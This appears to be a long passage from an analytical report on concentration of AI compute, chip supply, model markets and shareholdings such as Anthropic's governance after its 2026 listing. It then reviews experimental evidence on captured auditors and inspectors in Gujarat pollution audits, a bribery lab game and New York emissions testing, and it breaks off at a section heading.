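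Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports that he expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Half of the new capacity would then do more work than everything installed earlier. The forecast is about who uses the compute, and the two companies could reach such a share while cloud companies still owned most of the machines.

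### Design, manufacturing and memory

Chip design is much more concentrated than ownership. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia accounted for 65.5 percent of the compute shipped by the five main chip designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google was second with about 22 percent, followed by AMD and Amazon with about 5 percent each and Huawei with 3 percent. These shares give an HHI of about 4,820, at least three times the index for ownership.

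Nvidia's power over a customer depends on the customer's alternatives. Google and Amazon have their own chips, though an analyst cited by Epoch AI claims that Google still has to buy many from Nvidia because it cannot get enough of its own TPUs. Smaller cloud companies have fewer options, but Nvidia supports them and invests in some to prevent a few large buyers from dominating its market. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, is therefore partly responsible for the variety of cloud companies, which strengthens its position against its largest customers.

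Competing designers also depend on the same manufacturing steps. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the stage that joins processors to memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025. A company that controls either can decide which designers can expand. A blockade or earthquake in Taiwan would also disrupt most designers at once, a risk that the HHI for chip design does not measure.

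China's difficulties in making AI chips show how much power these suppliers have. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a market commentary by Heffernan, collects estimates from Epoch AI, the Center for a New American Security and others. An estimated 26 percent of the chips that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, makes with its 7-nanometre process are usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. The Dutch company ASML does not ship its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to China. A simpler Chinese machine announced in 2023 has never gone into use. High-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips, although the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make small quantities of a recent type.

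These estimates are second-hand and describe China's dependence, not each supplier's share of the world market. They do show that control over one step can be enough to limit chip production. China has large companies that design chips and build data centres, but its lack of Dutch machines and foreign memory still limits how many advanced chips it can make.

### The split by country

The newest figures are by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data relayed by the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. China received about 18 percent of the chips by number,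 but many were less powerful models.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or slightly more than 1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Counting them would raise China's share to between 7 and 13 percent, a range that contains the 10 percent figure for compute by destination.

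Trade records give some independent support for smuggling on this scale. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because gaps can also arise when customs officials in two countries classify goods differently.

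A chip's location does not determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about its own national figures, since customers can use many of the machines over the internet. As of early 2026, Chinese companies can legally rent advanced American chips in other countries. Oracle's cloud customers include ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A national share measures only how much compute a government could inspect, tax or shut down on its own territory. The United States also has power over chips elsewhere, because its export controls cover the American designs that most of the world uses.

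### Rented compute

A company that owns many AI chips may rent them out, sometimes to a direct competitor. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, whose AI division competes with it. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The rent is $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a year's rent is more than twice what Anthropic reportedly spent on all its cloud compute in 2025. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026, and others to the AI start-up Reflection AI.

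By mid-2026, SpaceX owned around 1.4 million H100-equivalents. After it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI. An index of ownership counts all 1.4 million as SpaceX's, while an index of use counts the leased chips as Anthropic's. Neither index covers how long the lease lasts or whether SpaceX can end it early, and those terms determine how much power SpaceX has over Anthropic, its competitor.

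Google and Anthropic have the same arrangement on a larger scale. Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic, while Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and so earns money from its growth. Google might lose a large customer if it cut Anthropic off, but it could still favour DeepMind when chips are scarce.

Anthropic is less exposed to pressure from any one chip owner if it can replace that owner's chips elsewhere. It rents from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave, which protects it better than renting from one company would. But Amazon's Trainium chips made up an estimated 52 percent of Anthropic's data-centre power at the end of 2025, and no other supplier could quickly replace that much. Anthropic has also ordered $21 billion of Google's TPUs, which it will own. They will make it less dependent on the companies it rents from, but it will still depend on Google's designs and on the factories that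 make the chips.

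## Measurements of models, distribution and ownership ties

A concentrated chip market does not have to lead to a concentrated market for AI models. Model developers compete harder than chip designers, and a model rarely remains the most capable for long. But many of these developers share investors and suppliers, so counting companies overstates their independence.

### Developers and prices

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 9 developers of language models for work such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of text models available rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent, or about half each year.

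A count of developers does not measure their size. If three developers each had 30 percent of sales and the other 44 shared the remaining 10 percent equally, the HHI would be about 2,700, well into the highly concentrated range. The OECD itself calls the market highly oligopolistic and says market share data are hard to obtain.

The OECD also tracks an "AI Economic Frontier", the set of models that offer the highest quality for a given price. In three years the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight, and models stay on it for only a few months. But a cheap model of modest ability can reach the frontier, so fewer than eight developers may be able to build the most capable models.

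Falling prices are also weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs fall usually cuts its prices too. The OECD's figures are prices per token, the small unit of text a model processes. AI agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do. If a token costs a fifth as much but an agent needs ten times as many, the task costs twice as much.

### Changes in the capability lead

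The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was exceptionally far ahead of its time or that competition has become much fiercer since.

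These figures are for individual models, and a company keeps the lead when one of its models overtakes another. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and was replaced by o1, which led for another 98. Together they kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days, more than half as long as GPT-4 did. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 together led for 119 consecutive days. The lead has therefore passed between companies less often than between models, and OpenAI has held five of the six longest leads.

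Some changes of leader also depend on tiny differences in score. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, although Epoch AI's confidence interval for each was more than 11 points wide. Google's best model in the same data scored about six points lower, and Meta's about seven.

When the leading companies are this close, customers can switch, and no company can exploit an exclusive ability for long. This closeness does less to limit a government with authority over all of them. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led the index since 2023 was American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

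### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge, because anyone with enough compute can run one. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which that day's best open-weight model would have matched the best closed model. The average lag was four months, compared with three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

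The method favors open-weight models. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the estimated lag to six months. Even six months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes don't release their best models.

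The lag is also longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber abilities and about seven months on a test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

Waiting six months for a model is a minor inconvenience for a hospital that wants to summarise patient notes, but a delay that long could be much more serious in computer security. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A closed developer that had this ability six months earlier could have used that time to protect other people's software or break into it. A lead of a few months could also grow if the leader used its models to speed up its own research.

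Competition from open-weight models depends on a small group of companies. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, the strongest open-weight models came from three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Alibaba offered its strongest model, Qwen3.7-Max, only as an online service. If the Chinese government told the country's companies to stop releasing weights, existing copies would still work, but open-weight models would probably fall further behind. That could remove much of the pressure they put on American developers.

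### Why model markets tend to concentrate

Vipra and Korinek's 2023 argument starts with the high cost of training. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $100. A developer with 100 million customers breaks even at $110 per customer, while a rival with 2 million has to charge $600. The rival can survive only if investors cover its losses until it grows, or if it sells something the leader does not.

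Economies of scope also let one company serve several markets more cheaply than several companies could. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so its developer can enter a new market without paying for training again. User feedback also favors concentration, because the developer of a popular model collects more conversations to learn from. Vipra and Korinek considered the effect of feedback minor compared with economies of scale.

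Much of this has held up. Developers behind the frontier compete intensely, open-weight models still trail the leading models, and cloud companies have many more ties to developers than before. The market for the most capable models is still concentrated but has not become a monopoly.

OpenAI's early lead proved less durable than the economies of scale might suggest. Vipra and Korinek called it the clear market leader in mid-2023. Anthropic's revenue was only $41 million that year, but it reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Vipra and Korinek had allowed for such a change, since they expected early leaders to keep their advantage only by investing heavily in products and distribution. Anthropic's success does not show that entry is easy, since the company has raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic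 filed before selling shares to the public.

One part of the natural monopoly argument looks weaker now, because a natural monopolist must be able to serve the whole market cheaply and chips are too scarce for that. According to *The Epoch Brief*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the capacity to supply tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to be growing about tenfold. A leader that runs out of capacity must turn customers away or raise its prices, which leaves room for rivals. The chip shortage may therefore be keeping more developers in business while giving chip owners more say over which ones can grow.

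Vipra and Korinek also worried that developers were selling below cost to drive out competitors. Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, but losses alone are poor evidence of such pricing because they include the cost of training future models. By the second quarter of 2026 it had an operating profit of $974 million, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

### Revenue and routes to customers

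Developers' shares of revenue would be better evidence than counts of developers, but they are hard to calculate. Anthropic published detailed accounts only in October 2026, when it prepared to go public. OpenAI is not expected to go public before 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, so it has not had to publish a comparable filing. Google and Meta earn some of their model revenue through search and advertising, where it is hard to separate from other revenue.

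Anthropic's own figures vary in reliability. American rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, and that requirement covers the $4.59 billion of revenue for 2025. The rules don't require an audit of interim results, so the 2026 figures are probably unaudited.

According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the year to the end of September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500. These figures measure how widely companies use Anthropic's models, but the same companies may also use OpenAI's or Google's. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and no customer provided more than 10 percent. Losing one of the five would hurt Anthropic, but no single customer can dictate terms to it.

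Owning a route to customers is a separate advantage. In 2023 Microsoft and Google each planned to charge businesses $30 per user per month for AI in their office software. Vipra and Korinek saw the identical prices as a possible sign of an emerging duopoly, since an employer that already pays for one of these assistants has less reason to buy another. The OECD still lists bundling and default settings among the main risks to competition in AI applications.

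Anthropic's growth is evidence against the strongest form of this worry. It has no operating system, search engine or office suite, and most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by usage. Anthropic may be a special case, because programmers choose their tools more deliberately than most office workers do. It also makes some of its sales through cloud companies' marketplaces.

### Tracing control through shareholdings

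One shareholder can control two companies that compete in public. In *The Network of Global Corporate Control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) used 2007 data on shareholdings among 43,060 transnational corporations to estimate how much of the corporations' combined value each shareholder could control, directly or through other companies. A core of 147 companies, which largely owned one another, held about 40 percent of that control.

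Three invented firms show how this works. A cloud company, A, owns 60 percent of a chip supplier, B, and 10 percent of an AI developer, C. The chip supplier owns 45 percent of C, and scattered investors own the other 45 percent. The cloud company's economic interest in C is its direct stake plus its share of B's stake:

10% + 60% × 45% = 37%

Its voting power is larger. It has a majority in B, so it can decide how B votes in C. It therefore controls 10 + 45 = 55 percent of the votes, a majority in the developer, although C's shareholder list would show it with only 10 percent.

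If B's shares in C carried no votes, A would have 10 of the 55 remaining voting shares, or 18 percent. It would no longer control C but would still be entitled to 37 percent of the profits. If A instead cut its stake in B to 49 percent, A would control neither company under a method that requires a majority for control. In practice, a shareholder with 49 percent usually wins if the other owners are scattered and many do not vote.

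The results depend on the rule for turning shares into control, and Vitali and colleagues tried more than one. Most companies in their core were financial firms, many of which hold shares for clients. The data don't show that these companies act together. The study measures the control that shareholders could exercise, which may be much more than they actually exercise.

### Who controls Anthropic

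Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Amazon and Google, which rent compute to Anthropic, together own 28.4 percent of the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Neither can vote those shares on ordinary matters.

| Holder | Economic stake | Votes | Other source of power |
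|---|---|---|---|
| Seven founders, through one special share | None from that share | 50.1% on most matters | Several of them manage the company |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees have no financial interest | Elects a majority of the board | |
| Amazon | 14.7% | None on ordinary matters | Cloud contract worth at least $110 billion |
| Google | 13.7% | None on ordinary matters | Cloud contract worth about $114.5 billion |

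The founders decide by majority how to use their special share, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, so four people can direct 50.1 percent of the votes. The trust is meant to check them, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The trust gains power if founders leave. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the special share begins to expire if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. This structure makes it very hard for an investor to capture Anthropic by buying shares, but it makes the public more dependent on a few founders. Anthropic argues that reducing the risks of AI requires control in fewer hands.

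Amazon and Google have other ways to influence Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. A developer that needs the money might hesitate to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, even though Google has no vote on the delay.

The cloud contracts may matter more than the ownership stakes. Anthropic had about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable. Other reports give lower totals because they count different things. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), for example, reports $417 billion in future leases. About $70.7 billion was due within 12 months of the end of September, just over four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue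 of $17 billion, so the company needs to keep growing or raising money to pay its suppliers.

Anthropic cannot cancel many of these commitments, which weakens any threat to take its business elsewhere. Amazon's stake makes it slightly less eager to exploit Anthropic, because if it raised Anthropic's rent by $1 billion a year, it would bear $147 million of the cost itself.

Google's stake could also soften competition. When a customer leaves Google's Gemini for Anthropic's Claude, Google loses the sale but owns 13.7 percent of any profit Anthropic makes from that customer, and may earn rent on the chips that serve them. Google still does better by keeping the customer, so the stake reduces its incentive to compete without removing it.

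### Chip suppliers and shared investors

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. These include companies that design AI chips, make memory for them or manufacture them. Nvidia bought $10 billion of the shares, or about 0.7 percent of Anthropic at the offer price.

A stake of that size would give Nvidia little power even if the shares carried votes. Nvidia's power comes from deciding who gets scarce chips, and owning shares in a customer gives it a reason to favour that customer in a shortage. But it also sells to Anthropic's competitors, and would lose business if they thought it was treating them unfairly and switched to other chip designs.

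Broadcom is a creditor as well as a shareholder. Rijo describes $42 billion of Broadcom notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent and carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing, it would owe about $65 billion after five years. A lender gains influence mainly when a borrower can't repay, because it can then demand concessions.

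Microsoft has a financial interest in both leading developers. By 2023 it had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and Vipra and Korinek reported that this gave it the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud services at the time. An exclusive supplier can slow a developer down even if it has no votes in the company. But exclusivity also makes the supplier's revenue depend heavily on one customer's success.

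A map based only on voting shares would show Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia with almost no control over Anthropic. To describe their influence, a network study of AI companies would also have to record supply contracts, loans and conditions on funding. It would then need a way to compare these ties, since there is no obvious common measure for a board seat and a chip contract.

### Hugging Face and Cursor

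The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek had listed eight large technology companies as investors in Hugging Face, including Nvidia and its competitors AMD, Intel and Google. The purchase would give Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, control of a service in which it and several competitors had held minority stakes.

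As owner, Nvidia could make models easier to run on its own chips than on a competitor's, decide which models the site promotes, or watch which ones are becoming popular. It has promised to keep the site open, but it could break that promise. Two other limits may be more reliable. Anyone can copy open-weight models to another website, and Nvidia profits when many companies run these models because they need chips to do it.

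The case of Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, shows the power of a model supplier. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed date of 12 November. SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, one of OpenAI's direct competitors. Vipra and Korinek had warned in 2023 that a developer could withdraw access from businesses built on its model, and would have more reason to do so once it competed with them.

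OpenAI's power over Cursor is limited because Cursor can use SpaceXAI's models or open-weight ones, and because OpenAI gives up a customer's revenue by refusing to supply it. Cursor's users will hardly notice the switch if the alternatives are nearly as good, but if programmers strongly prefer OpenAI's models, Cursor could lose many of them over a lag of even a few months. A developer may also have a legitimate reason to refuse to supply a competitor, such as protecting its methods from imitation. But a start-up that depends on one developer's models now has to consider that it could lose access to them if it sells itself to another developer.

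## Experiments and natural experiments with inspectors and regulators

Shares of chips, revenue and votes show who might be able to capture whom, but not whether a different arrangement of overseers would prevent capture. To learn that, researchers have to change the arrangement for some firms and not others, or find a place where something close to that happened. The strongest such studies concern factory pollution, car testing, finance and laboratory games, and none involves AI. They provide much clearer evidence for taking the choice of overseer away from firms than for adding overseers.

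### The Gujarat audit experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in India, required plants with a high potential for pollution to file an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

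The system had several safeguards against the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Within these limits, plants in Gujarat were free to choose their own auditors.

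Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told them that the audits were unreliable. Plants also reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

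All 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions took part in the experiment, which ran for two years from 2009. A random draw put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, arriving unannounced and measuring the same pollutants in the same places.

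In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

A 20 percent chance of a recheck is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If the colleges picked readings independently, an auditor that falsified one reading at each of ten plants would have only an 11 percent chance that none of the ten would be rechecked. The colleges also could not win business by being lenient, because they were not certified to audit plants of this type.

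### Effects on reports and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that they might do so. The table compares the two sets of readings for all pollutants. The figures for the new rules are the figures for the old rules plus the estimated effects of the reform.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
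| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Under the old rules, about 44 percent of readings were actually over the limit, so the auditors concealed nearly two-thirds of the violations. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

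When auditors lied, they most often reported a reading just below the limit, which would attract less attention than a very clean one. For soot and dust, 73 percent of their readings under the old rules fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Only 19 percent of the colleges' readings fell in that range, and 59 percent were over the limit. The colleges' readings would also have clustered just below the limit if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if industry had captured the process that set the limit and obtained one that plants could narrowly meet.

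The reform made the same audit firms report more honestly, and did not only attract more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules, compared with 15 points across all firms. The same-firm result is less certain when measured by the gap between the auditor's reading and the college's, because that sample is much smaller. Still, it suggests that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who hires it. If a government approved only auditors with good records, they could still become lenient once clients were free to drop them.

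Pollution was also lower under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions across the sample, including at plants that had filed no audit. To combine pollutants with different units, they expressed each one in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings are spread. The average difference was 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30, though the average reading was 191.

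Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings. They preferred the larger, uncapped figure because those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and most of them remained over the limit. Honest reports gave these plants a good reason to clean up but gave mild offenders almost none, because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, compared with more than 70 percent of cases where the reading was over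 ten times the limit.

### What the experiment tested

The experiment tested the four parts of the reform together, so it cannot separate their effects. There were too few plants to test each part alone, and some parts might not work alone. If auditors had received higher pay without any checks, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. With rechecks but no random assignment, auditors could still have attracted clients by being known as lenient. With random assignment at the old price, the fee would not have covered the tests. Duflo and colleagues mention a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

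There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been declining, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that season could have caused part of the jump.

The reform ended each plant's free choice of auditor and its control over the fee, and added a second body to check some of the auditor's work. That second body resembles the separate investigator in the bribery model by Hiriart and colleagues, since it made a corrupt bargain with the auditor riskier. Each plant had one auditor under either set of rules, and many of the auditors came from the same firms, so the experiment did not test whether more auditors are better than fewer.

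The same team also roughly doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the experiment's funders, gives preliminary results. The regulator found more violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that the extra inspections did little because several steps still lay between an inspection and a penalty. The difference between this estimate and the 0.21 from the audit reform could also be chance, so the experiment does not establish that honest auditors work better than additional inspections.

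Two years may also be too short to reveal how firms adapt. The researchers warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, so the regulator could spend something on preventing collusion and the benefits would still exceed the costs.

### Two officials who must agree

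Anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", a simple form of joint approval in which two officials must approve a decision. If each official would take part in a quarter of corrupt deals, and they decided independently, both would agree to only about 6 percent. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this prediction with 192 participants in Munich and found that requiring two officials increased corruption.

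In his game, a client starts each round with 12 units of money and can offer some of it to an official as a bribe. The experimenter triples the bribe, on the assumption that money is worth more to a poor official than to a rich client. If the official rejects the bribe, two-thirds of the tripled amount goes to the public. An official who accepts keeps all of it and decides whether to do the client a favour in return. The favour costs the official 4 units, earns the client 16 and costs the public 24. If the official keeps the bribe and does nothing, the public loses only 4.

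Suppose the client pays 5. If the official returns the favour, each ends the round with 23 units, 11 more than they started with. An official who keeps the bribe and does nothing ends with 27 and leaves the client with 7. A selfish official would therefore cheat the client in the last round, and a client who expected this would pay nothing. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Real players often trust each other anyway, because a client who gets the favour will probably pay again. Each group played ten rounds together, which gave trust time to develop.

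In some sessions two officials decided together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange written messages for a minute. If that did not settle the matter, the corrupt deal failed, so either official could veto it.

| Version of the game | Corrupt deals completed | Average bribe |
|---|---|---|
| One official, always with the same client | 25% | 3.2 |
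| One official, alternating between two clients | 25% | 3.2 |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.6 |
| Two officials, who split the tripled bribe | 42% | 4.2 |

Pairs of officials completed far more corrupt deals than single officials did, even when they had to share the bribe. Clients offered more when the bribe had to be shared, which suggests they expected sharing to make the officials more reluctant.

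The officials' first choices, made before they saw each other's, help to explain the result. In the version with full bribes, both officials initially wanted to go ahead in 24 percent of deals, and they disagreed in another 32 percent. If only these first choices had counted, the share of deals that went ahead would have been almost the same as with one official. But the officials settled 73 percent of their disagreements in favour of corruption, which nearly doubled that share. When they split the bribe, both initially wanted to go ahead in 22 percent of deals, and they settled 53 percent of their disagreements in favour of corruption.

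So the second veto gave no protection even before the officials conferred, and conferring made things worse. The first figure has two likely causes. Officials who had played several rounds together had learned what to expect from each other, so even their separate choices were not independent. They also knew that a disagreement would give them a second chance, and might have chosen differently if the first choice had been final.

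Of 132 statements in the written messages officials used to persuade each other, 56 percent were about getting more money from the client, either by returning the favour so that the bribes continued or by withholding the favour to demand a larger bribe. Only 12 percent mentioned the harm to others. That harm was real, because the public's losses came out of other participants' earnings or, in some sessions, a donation to Doctors Without Borders. Pairs were also better at corruption than single officials, in that they tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones.

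The game omits most of the features that are supposed to make a second overseer useful. Nobody could catch or punish the officials, and both gained from the same corrupt deal. The setup resembles two colleagues in one office more than two agencies with separate duties and budgets. An official whose pay depended on exposing the other, like the Gujarat colleges that rechecked an auditor's work, might have used the veto. The stakes were also small, since participants earned about €14 on average.

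The result may also depend on which side has to decide jointly. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) applied the requirement to the briber's side instead. It had no effect when the game was played once, but it reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Repetition did not help the two bribers as it seems to have helped Schikora's pairs of officials. Requiring two executives to approve a company's dealings with an auditor might offer some protection, but the evidence is too mixed and limited to rely on.

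### Garages that compete for drivers

Drivers in New York State can choose which garage tests their car's exhaust, as in the British tests mentioned earlier, and the state has records of how garages respond. Private garages do the testing, and a driver whose car fails can have it retested elsewhere. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere at the time of the study, so garages can't compete by charging less. They want the driver's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

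Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers were 11 percent less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car. To see whether this pressure affected test results, they compared garages with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They adjusted for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

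Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, which is a little over 1 percent of all failures, since only 7 percent of cars failed. The first competitor probably had about three times this effect, and further ones kept raising the pass rate until a garage had five or six. The researchers roughly estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years if no garage had faced a competitor within 0.2 miles.

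Perhaps garages in busy areas see cars in better condition, or mechanics who work near one another learn the same tricks. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans, are a good check on the second possibility because they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

A difference in the rules for older and newer cars helps test both explanations. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can cheat by erasing the stored faults just beforehand. Erasing them also resets several indicators, which are set again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, but newer cars could have only one, which made this kind of cheating harder. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by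 about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Cheating explains this pattern better than differences in maintenance do, although older cars also fail more often for ordinary reasons.

New garages responded most strongly to competition. Their pass rate rose by about 0.29 percentage points for each nearby competitor, compared with 0.07 for established garages. Almost three-quarters of new garages closed within two years, so they badly needed customers. But new garages with no competitor nearby were stricter than established ones. Competition had no clear effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

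Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot firmly establish cause, because garages choose where to open and may prefer areas that differ in ways the data do not record. The full effect of letting drivers choose could also be much larger than the effect they measured, because even a garage with no competitor within two blocks has competitors a short drive away. Earlier studies of an older exhaust test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently.

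The threat of losing a licence did not stop garages in New York from becoming more lenient when they had competitors nearby. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of testing facilities, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. A regulatory market for AI would rely on the same kind of threat, but New York had the advantage of being able to send an undercover inspector with a car already known to be faulty.

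Inspectors were lenient whether prices were free or fixed. In Gujarat, auditors set their own prices and could undercut one another by skipping the measurements. Garages in New York could not cut the price of a test, so they competed by passing more cars. In both systems, clients could switch to another inspector.

### Rating agencies and bank examiners

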